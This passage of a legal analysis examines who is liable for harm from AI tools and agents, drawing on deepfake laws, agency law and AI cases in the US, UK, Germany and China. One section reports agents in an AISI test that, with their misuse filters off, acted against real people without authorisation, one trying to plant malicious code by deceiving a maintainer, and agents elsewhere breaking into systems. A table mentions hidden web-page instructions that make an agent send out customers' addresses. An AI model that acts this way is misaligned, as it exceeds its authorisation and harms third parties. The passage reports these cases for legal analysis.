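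**California's AB 621** has been in force since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says it lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the creation or disclosure of sexual deepfakes. The law is strictest with a "deepfake pornography service", which it defines by primary purpose (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). It presumes that whoever runs such a service knew that the person depicted did not consent. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill also included a presumption against hosting companies and other suppliers that keep serving such a site for 30 days after receiving evidence about it. A general chatbot does not have the primary purpose that defines these services, so a victim suing its provider would need to prove knowledge or recklessness.

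**Minnesota's nudification ban.** Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* imposes liability without requiring knowledge. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not "allow a user" to turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate part that the original did not show. Each violation can cost up to $500,000, and victims can recover up to three times their actual damages. The law exempts tools that users need technical skill to shape the picture with. That should cover conventional photo-editing software, but probably not an open-weight model that requires skill only to install.

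The ban applies even when the person pictured consents. xAI says it does not object to outlawing the spread of fake nudes without consent, but argues that this statute "extends far beyond that goal", News From The States reports. xAI sued in July 2026 under the First Amendment, with the Justice Department's support.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI's delay in suing suggested a lack of irreparable harm (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026)). He left the constitutional question for later, but accepted the state's view that "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a single sentence without reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban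 as xAI Appeals* (2026)).

**The AI LEAD Act.** Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced this bill in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury despite the user's own crime.

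### A provider that knows

Knowledge of misuse has very different consequences under these rules.

| Rule | What the victim or government must show | Effect of knowing about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright after *Cox* | Inducement, or a service tailored to infringement | Not enough for liability |
| Aiding and abetting | Knowing, substantial and culpable help | Necessary, but not enough without substantial help |
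| Negligence | A duty and a lack of reasonable care | Makes the harm foreseeable, so doing nothing is riskier |
| Defective design | An unsafe design that caused the injury | Not required, but evidence that the danger was real |
| Take It Down Act | A valid request that the platform did not honour in time | A valid request starts the 48 hours |
| California's AB 621 | For a general tool, knowing or reckless help | Can make continued help unlawful |
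| Minnesota's ban (on hold) | A service that let a user nudify someone | Makes no difference |

Suppose an image service learns that one subscriber has made two hundred pictures of a copyrighted video game character and two hundred fake nudes of a classmate. Under *Cox*, the service can keep supplying pictures of the character without becoming contributorily liable, provided it does not encourage infringement. If it keeps supplying the nudes, it risks liability under the California statute and for negligence, and perhaps for aiding and abetting. *Taamneh* would be little help, because the service would know what that particular customer was doing.

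This is partly because copyright owners cannot sue for negligence, whereas the classmate can rely on ordinary tort law, where failure to take reasonable care is the usual basis for a claim.

A provider is also less certain of what negligence law requires it to do. Blocking the subscriber's requests and closing the account would be obvious steps, and Tumbler Ridge suggests that the provider may also need to watch for a second account. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban and to set up procedures for referring threats to the police. Reporting is the hardest of these measures to calibrate. A company that reports every alarming conversation will send police to the homes of novelists and unhappy teenagers who would never have hurt anyone, and some of those teenagers may stop confiding in anybody.

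## AI agents: whose act it is when the software acts

Someone who gives an agent a goal, such as running a profitable shirt shop, may not have asked for any of the steps it takes, whereas someone who types a prompt for a picture has at least asked for that picture. If one of the agent's steps is unlawful, perhaps nobody intended it or even knew about it.

When an AI agent acts, secondary liability is hard to apply. It requires a direct wrongdoer, and software cannot be one because it is not a legal person. In copyright this problem is manageable because liability is strict, so a court only has to decide whose act the copying was. Fraud and hacking are harder because they require knowledge or intent. The law firm Shumaker points out that statutes about what a person "knows" or "intends" may force courts to decide whose conduct and intent count when an agent acts. If nobody had the required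 knowledge or intent, there was no direct wrong for anyone to be secondarily liable for.

### Tool, employee or contractor

Agency law applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. A contract that the agent had authority to make binds the principal. An employer must also pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the employee carefully.

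AI agents are not agents in this sense, because agency requires two persons who consent to the relationship. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) notes that agency law has long regarded computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, the shirt-selling agent is the user's tool, like a delivery van.

Whether an AI agent counts as a tool or an employee matters most when the user was careful. A business has to pay if its driver carelessly runs someone over, even if it chose the driver well. If the van's brakes fail without warning, the business is usually not liable, though the manufacturer may be. Treating an AI agent as a tool would therefore leave many victims without a claim against a careful user, unless liability is strict. Treating it as an employee would make the user liable whenever a human in the same job would have been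 at fault. That is better for victims, but a court would have to judge software by the standard of a reasonable person.

It is also unclear whose employee the agent would be. The user sets the task and can end it, but the provider trained the model, decides what it will refuse, and can change its behaviour. Courts face a similar dispute when one business lends a worker to another, such as a crane driver who comes with a hired crane. They commonly ask which business controlled the particular act that went wrong. For an AI agent, the answer might change from one step to the next.

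A court could instead treat the provider as an independent contractor that carries out the user's task on its own machines. People who hire independent contractors ordinarily are not liable for the contractors' wrongs, so this approach would leave most of the liability with the provider.

### Contracts made by software

American contract law adopted the tool rule long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each one. Under the act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also upholds contracts made this way if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

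If the shirt-selling agent orders five hundred blank shirts, the user will therefore probably have to pay for them. The agent may also accept a printing company's terms, under which the user promises that they own every design and will cover the printer's losses if they don't. The user could then owe the printer money over a picture they have never seen. The 1999 act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with another party's program, but it does not give users the same right when their own agent makes the mistake.

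This is reasonable in contract law, because the printer cannot see what the user told the agent, and the user chose to do business by machine. The argument is weaker in tort. The owner of the plumber character never relied on the agent's authority, and the contract rules do not address whether the provider should share the cost of an injury.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case on agents concerns shopping with Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser loads a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for what to do next on the page, but they never contact Amazon's servers.

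Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon wanted Comet to disclose the agent in its user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a website, which would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity declined. Amazon's complaint alleges that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company. Amazon sued in November 2025 after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed.

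Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) supported its claim. Power, a rival social network, accessed Facebook accounts with the account holders' consent and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent did not make the continued access authorized. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that no court had applied that framework to AI agents before this dispute. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied it and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's systems.

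The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on August 4, 2026. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out the reasoning of Judge Milan Smith, who wrote for a unanimous panel. The Supreme Court has described "access" as entering a computer system or part of one, and Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's. The Assistant could not have gained access on Perplexity's behalf either, because the statute punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company, and Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because that court had assumed access and mostly discussed authorization.

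The hacking law is also a criminal statute, so the panel read any ambiguity against liability. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. A similar California statute defines access more broadly, but the panel held that it too focuses on the person who gains access or causes it. The panel also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak.

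Despite the concern for shoppers, the result could expose them to liability. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, the user may also be the one who lacks authorization, and the panel did not decide whether users had it. In comments on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users. A footnote in the opinion leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. But Amazon may not want to act against its own customers. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed any accounts over the Assistant.

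The panel wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions that remain open, including tort claims, whether Perplexity had authorization, and whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss the statute requires. The panel also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one that gains access. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

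Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. Amazon's lawsuit continues in the trial court.

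### Whose machine, or whose errand?

The ruling depends on Comet running on the user's computer, which not every agent does. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that operate through users' browsers and devices.

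A shopper might not notice the difference between these designs. Which machine contacted Amazon is somewhat relevant under a statute about entering computers. It is much less relevant to other wrongs, because a false accusation or a copied picture does the same damage whichever computer it came from.

Wu would have courts presume that a provider shares its user's permission to enter a site as long as the agent is doing what the user asked. The provider would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as a commercial project. Wu borrows the idea from the old rule that an employer answers for wrongs a worker commits on the job but not for those committed on a "frolic", meaning a trip of the worker's own.

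As a rule about permission to enter, the errand test is more durable than one based on where the software runs. It is less helpful for other wrongs, and Wu does not propose it for them. For example, an agent asked to design shirts that sell can copy a famous character because doing so serves the user's goal. The test would then put the whole responsibility on the user, even though the provider built the system that picked the character. It would hold the provider responsible only if the provider's own interests had shaped the choice.

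Perplexity has described its software in different ways. When Amazon first threatened it, Perplexity wrote that "software is also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent", according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*. In court, it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address. The two descriptions can be reconciled, because Perplexity presented the "employee" as working for the user. But an employee uses judgment, and a company that advertises its agent's judgment will find it harder to persuade a court that the agent is only a tool.

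### Air Canada and Workday

When a business uses AI to deal with the public, courts can more easily find someone to hold responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a grandmother's death. It wrongly indicated that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

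Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages.

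*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is famous partly because the airline's argument was so bad. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. The tribunal did not need to decide whether software can be an agent, because the airline had been careless about its own website. It also did not have to consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should share liability.

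In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, a job applicant sued the software supplier for discrimination rather than the employers. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used it and got none of them.

Federal employment discrimination statutes cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claims against Workday proceed on that basis, because Mobley alleged that employers had handed the company their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet or email program, which only helps an employer carry out its own decisions. She treated the company as the agent rather than its software, which avoids the difficulty that software is not a person. In 2025 she let the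 age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged forty or over. Neither ruling required Mobley to prove that the software had discriminated.

Lin's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI system is always the customer's tool. Much of the difference from *Amazon v. Perplexity* comes from the statutes. The one in that case punishes hackers, so courts read it narrowly, while the ones Lin applied protect workers and expressly mention agents. But her distinction, based on how much of the decision the customer handed over, could be useful elsewhere. For example, a shopper who asks for a particular brand of toilet paper hands over very little, while a user who asks for a profitable shop hands over almost everything.

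The drawback is that users could try to avoid liability by giving vague instructions. That danger is smaller if the provider is liable in addition to the user. *Mobley* is a good model here because holding Workday liable would not excuse an employer that discriminated.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). An analysis prepared for the California Legislature gave the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient. Without the rule, the defendant might argue that it is not liable because the system acted independently.

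AB 316 does not create any liability. The injured person still has to prove a wrong such as negligence, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants may also present evidence that someone else was at fault. A provider therefore cannot blame the software, but it can still blame the user, as Perplexity did against Amazon. The statute also applies to users, who cannot defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

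Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble. A company may argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, which is permitted but sounds very much like the argument AB 316 forbids. A sensible way to separate the two is to ask what kind of harm was predictable. A provider can easily foresee that an agent designing shirts will sometimes copy a character, even if it can't foresee which one. However, AB 316 is unlikely to affect the owner of the plumber character, because federal law determines the defences to a federal copyright claim.

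### When the operator switches the safeguards off

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how negligence law could apply when nobody chose the harmful act. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that it ran 122 times with several models in July 2026. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations that AISI had not authorized. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, though AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

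A law that requires intent is a poor fit for such a case. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a consensus that the companies probably did not violate the federal hacking law, partly because that law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in.

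Negligence is a better fit, because a court would ask what precautions the operator took. AISI controlled the internet connection, the filters and the instructions. Its monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran, and general security monitoring raised an alert only afterwards. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. If the code had caused damage, the victim's lawyer would have cited that admission as evidence of negligence.

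AISI could reply that such settings were common among testers, and that it had not expected the agents to act against real people. Common practice helps a defendant in American negligence law but is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did without them. Now that AISI has published its report, anyone who runs a similar test has a much weaker argument that the behaviour was unexpected.

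The developers' responsibility is less clear. They had let AISI, a specialist tester, turn off their filters, so AISI is the better party to blame for whatever the filters would have stopped. But the developers had also given the models safety training, and AISI left out an instruction not to deceive people, partly because earlier experience suggested that models with such training did not need one. An ordinary customer who received an agent with its filters already off would have a much better argument than AISI that the developer was responsible.

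### Who chose the step, and who could have stopped it

No single rule in these cases works for every agent. The sensible results depend mostly on who chose the harmful step and who could have prevented it.

| Who chose the step | Example | Who could have stopped it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user tells the agent to sell shirts showing the famous plumber. | The user; also the provider, if it hosts the agent | The user, plus the provider if it encouraged this or is vicariously liable |
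| The provider | The provider sets the agent to use designs from a library it knows to be pirated. | The provider | The provider, and the user for any sales |
| An outsider | A web page contains hidden instructions that make the agent send out customers' addresses. | Mainly the provider, through better design | The outsider, plus the provider or user if careless |
| Nobody | The agent picks the plumber because it expects the shirts to sell. | The user, by checking designs; the provider, by requiring approval | The user for the sales; the provider's share is disputed |

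The shirt-selling agent belongs in the last row. The sales are fairly easy to attribute to the user, who owns the shop, keeps the money, and is the seller under the contract rules. Copyright liability is strict, so the user is liable for selling the shirts even without having seen the design.

It is harder to decide who made the picture. The user did not select the character and pressed a button only once, at the beginning. The Second Circuit's ruling in *ABKCO v. Sagan* might even help the user in New York, because Sagan was not directly liable for copying he had told an employee to do. The more an agent resembles an employee, the stronger this argument is. The provider would answer that the agent obeys commands automatically, like Cablevision's video recorder. The character's owner can avoid the dispute by suing the user over the sales alone.

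Even if a court decided that the provider had made the picture, the user might still be vicariously liable for it. The user kept the proceeds and could have stopped the agent at any time, rather like the Green stores with their record counters. One objection is that customers do not supervise the companies whose services they buy.

The owner has a stronger vicarious claim against the provider than they would have against an image service. A hosted agent uploads the design and lists the shirts itself, so the provider could block the sale as well as the image. If the provider also took a percentage of the shop's revenue, that would be good evidence of direct profit. A contributory claim would probably fail under *Cox*, because a general-purpose agent has many lawful uses and this provider did not encourage copying.

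The easiest precaution would be for the agent to show the user each design and ask for approval before selling it. Many people would recognize the plumber at once. Approval would also move the case toward the first row, because a user who saw the character and clicked "yes" chose to sell it. A court should therefore look at what the agent showed the user, since a clear picture with a warning gives the user a better chance to make that choice than a request to approve forty listings at once.

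All of this depends on records that the user may not have. HaystackID notes that the user's prompts, the session history and the agent's action log may be spread across the user's device and the provider's servers, and that the provider may delete its part on its own schedule. If the owner sues only the user, the provider is not a party to the case and has no automatic duty to preserve anything. The user might then need a subpoena to obtain the log showing that the agent picked the plumber.

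## How courts in Europe, Britain and China divide responsibility

An American court deciding who made the plumber picture would probably look at who pressed the button or chose the character. Courts in Munich and Guangzhou, facing similar facts, looked at who built or ran the system and held the provider responsible for what a user's prompt produced. A London court did the same in a trademark claim. Most of these are trial court rulings, and higher courts may still change some of them.

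### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics by nine well-known German authors, largely word for word, in answer to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court I upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

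According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, the court found that the model contained a copy of the lyrics because it had memorized them, and that ChatGPT made another copy when it delivered them to a user. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this exception covers preparing training data, but not training that leaves the lyrics inside the model.

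OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The Munich Regional Court disagreed. According to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*, the court reasoned that OpenAI alone had designed and trained the model, so the model's ability to memorize lyrics came from OpenAI. It also found that the model and its parameters, not the user, largely determined the outputs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* adds that the court saw prompts as merely triggering the model's internal processes.

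The Munich ruling is close to Pager's argument that a provider is directly liable if it supplied the protected expression. It is nearly the reverse of *Cartoon Network*, where the customer was held to have made the copy even though Cablevision had designed the system. But the Munich ruling may not protect every user. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports the holding as saying that *simple* prompts do not transfer liability to the user. A user who pasted in half a song and prompted repeatedly for the rest would be in a weaker position, and one who posted the result on a website would be committing a separate infringement.

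The court made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements, though it acknowledged that removing a text from a trained model is difficult. Bird & Bird suggests that compliance may require internal rules on outputs, filters that block reproductions, and licences or retraining for later versions.

Even a perfect filter would keep the lyrics from users but leave a copy in the model. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, the judges distinguished the model from the filtering software around it, and treated the model's ability to reproduce the lyrics as evidence that it had memorized them. Clifford Chance contrasts this with *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which an American judge seemed to regard memorization as irrelevant if filters kept users from reaching the works.

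If a model contains copies of the lyrics, an open-weight developer that publishes it in Germany may be distributing those copies, whatever anyone does with the file afterwards. The copyright owner would not need to prove that a user infringed.

Clifford Chance criticizes the judgment for not clearly separating liability for training, for using the model and for generating outputs, and for not considering where the training took place. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The Suno judgment is not final either.

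### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. It rejected a claim of "secondary infringement", which in British law means dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing or selling pirated novels, when the dealer knows or has reason to believe they are infringing. The term does not refer to liability for what somebody else did.

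Getty relied on this rule because its more obvious claims had failed. It dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and its copyright claim over outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty complained about. Its remaining argument was that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because making it in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyrights, and that importing and distributing it there was therefore unlawful (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

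Justice Joanna Smith agreed that the "article" someone deals in can be intangible, so software is not automatically exempt (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced protected works cannot be an infringing copy (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

The courts in London and Munich therefore seem to disagree about whether a model contains the works it was trained on, partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show a language model reproducing lyrics nearly verbatim, while Clifford Chance notes that Smith had no evidence of Stable Diffusion memorizing any specific work. A copyright owner who could show that an image model had memorized a particular photograph might do better in London than Getty did.

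Smith gave Getty permission to appeal the findings on secondary copyright infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Getty argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. The judge said the question has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, a developer could be liable in Britain for supplying a model that it trained abroad without a licence, even if no user produced an infringing picture.

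The trademark ruling is the part that concerns users. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put a Getty watermark on their pictures, and Smith found infringement in limited circumstances. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that she held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because the company had ultimate control over the training data. Her reasoning resembles the Munich court's, but the facts were easier. Hardly anyone who asks for a photograph wants another company's watermark across it, so blaming the user would have been strange. The case would be harder if the user had asked for a character by name.

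English courts have not yet decided who legally makes an infringing picture generated by an AI system. If they chose the user, a copyright owner suing the AI provider would have to rely on older rules about helping others infringe. In *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords refused to hold a manufacturer liable for a twin-deck cassette recorder that copied tapes at high speed, although its advertising promoted that feature. In *Lifestyle Equities v. Ahmed* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that a person who assists someone else's infringement must know the essential facts that make it wrongful. British law is closer to US law than to German law on this issue, although requiring knowledge of the facts is less demanding than requiring intent, as *Cox v. Sony* does.

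### The two Ultraman cases

A Shanghai company that holds the Chinese rights to Ultraman, a superhero from Japanese television, won two cases in 2024 over AI pictures of the character. One was against a service that generated the pictures, and the other was against a platform where users shared tools for generating them.

In the first case, decided in February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that a company had itself infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character Ultraman. The company ran a website that sold AI image generation to its members, using a model it had bought access to rather than trained. When a person asked for Ultraman, the site returned pictures substantially similar to Ultraman Tiga, a version of the character.

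Under Chinese law, a court can order an infringer to stop without finding fault, but it can award damages only if it finds fault. The Guangzhou court compared the company's conduct with what a reasonable provider would have done, relying partly on China's 2023 rules for generative AI services. It found the company at fault for having no channel through which copyright owners could complain, failing to warn users against infringing other people's rights, and failing to label its pictures as AI-generated. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the owner sought.

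By the time of the hearing, the company had blocked the word "Ultraman", but typing "Tiga" still produced the character. The court told it to extend its keyword filter until users who entered ordinary prompts about Ultraman could no longer get infringing pictures. "Ordinary" is a sensible limit because it does not require a provider to stop every user determined to get around the filter. But it is unclear how the limit applies to our plumber example, since a request for a moustache and a red cap is ordinary but does not mention the character. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model.

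In *GEMA*, OpenAI was responsible because it had designed and trained the system. The Guangzhou company had done neither, but was liable for offering the service. A deployer in China therefore cannot count on the developer being held responsible in its place, although it might recover its losses under its contract with the developer.

The second case concerned a platform in Hangzhou where users fine-tuned image models and shared the results. Some users had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, used them to train small add-on files known as LoRAs, and published those files. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped users infringe but had not infringed directly, because the users had supplied the pictures and trained the add-ons. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024, and the platform had to pay 30,000 yuan.

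This is based on China's Civil Code, which makes an internet service share liability if it knew or *should have known* that a user was infringing and did not take necessary measures. To decide what the platform should have known, the court considered how the service worked and made money, how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, and what the platform could have done about it. Ultraman is extremely well known in China, the add-ons were easy to find on the platform's pages, and the platform earned money from its users' activity. The court concluded that the platform had not taken reasonable care.

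The hobbyist who publishes a plumber generator on a model-sharing site would create nearly the same situation as in the Hangzhou case. Failing to notice the infringement would not make the site contributorily liable in the United States after *Cox*, but the Hangzhou court held the platform liable for that failure. The platform's duty began before anyone complained, at least for a character this famous, though the court did not expect it to check every file for every obscure drawing.

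The platform was liable only for helping others infringe, yet it paid three times as much as the company that infringed directly. The two courts had different facts and wide discretion, so the comparison proves little about how Chinese courts set damages, but it suggests that secondary infringers do not pay much less for being secondary.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects hosts much as section 512 does, but it covers illegal content of every kind, from pirated films to defamation. A host is not liable for user-provided material if it does not know that the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. A sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, and a host that voluntarily looks for illegal content in good faith does not lose its protection for doing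 so.

The exemption covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". The subscriber who asked for a picture of a plumber provided only a sentence, and the provider's model generated the face. According to an introductory passage of the act, the exemption should not be available for information that comes from the intermediary itself. As with section 512, a provider might therefore be protected for storing the picture but probably not for generating it.

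The exemption fits better when a user supplies the illegal material. A site that hosts the hobbyist's plumber generator stores a user's file. If someone makes a fake nude with an AI tool and posts it on a social network, the network stores a user's picture, even if the company that made the tool owns the network. But when Grok posts the picture in reply to a user, as it did on X, no user has provided the picture in the usual sense.

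A Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, suggests how courts may treat statements that an AI invents. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps by confusing them with other companies. The court issued a temporary injunction and treated Google as a direct infringer because the overview was Google's own content, not a list of search results. According to a Techdirt post, the connections appeared in none of the linked sources. That made the case for holding Google responsible about as strong as it could be. If the software had accurately summarized a false newspaper article, the court would have had to decide whether repeating an accusation also makes it the provider's own.

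Since 2019, EU copyright law has also made large sites that share users' uploads, such as YouTube, directly liable for those uploads unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that owners have identified. They must also let lawful material through, including parody. An American reformer might want a similar list-based safe harbor for AI. The EU rule applies to works that users upload, so it would cover a gallery of generated pictures only if a court treated subscribers as having uploaded them.

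### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, is now considering its first case on generative AI. The case involves Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites. In 2023, one of them reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarize that article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini described a special pool, 25 metres long and 15 wide, and critics who worried about the dolphins, neither of which appeared in the article.

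Like Company sued under a right that the EU gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. The Hungarian court referred several questions to the Court of Justice. One of them, which IE-Forum quotes, is whether the provider is the one reproducing an article when a chatbot displays it in response to a prompt that quotes or refers to it. The law-firm commentary in IP STARS calls this question very complex because a user may have written the prompt specifically to obtain a copy.

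The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarizes the advisory opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court on November 3, 2026. In his view, publishers do not own the facts they report, but a chatbot may infringe if it gets around a paywall or similar barrier to reach an article, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. He considers the provider responsible for such uses when they are inherent in its business model, or when it has not adopted suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

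The second of those conditions comes almost word for word from *YouTube and Cyando* (2021). The Court of Justice held that a video platform does not normally infringe merely because its users upload protected films, but that it does if it knows, or ought to know, that users generally share such material and still fails to adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Szpunar's proposal would apply that standard to software that writes its own answers.

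This rule would be unwelcome to Perplexity, whose defence in New York is that its users ask for particular articles. The user in Like Company also picked out one article, and under Szpunar's approach that choice would not by itself free the provider of responsibility. An answer engine that depends on retrieving news might be responsible even with good filters, because retrieving news is its business. If courts extended the rule to ordinary copyright, an image service that occasionally draws a famous character could argue that copying is not inherent in what it sells, and its responsibility would then probably depend on the quality of its filter.

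The opinion favoured Google on some points, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as a defeat. Szpunar thought Like Company's dolphin example probably does not infringe. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, but added that EU law generally permits training under the exception for text and data mining. OpenAI could cite that view in its appeal against GEMA. GEMA would answer that the Munich court objected to lyrics that stayed in the model. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) warned that his views on such matters were sometimes provisional.

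The opinions of Advocates General do not bind the court, and its judges have only begun to deliberate. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, has urged them to be cautious. Their judgment will settle the EU law at issue for national courts, including those in Germany, but it is up to the court in Budapest to decide who owes damages in this dispute.

### Product liability, and the directive that Europe dropped

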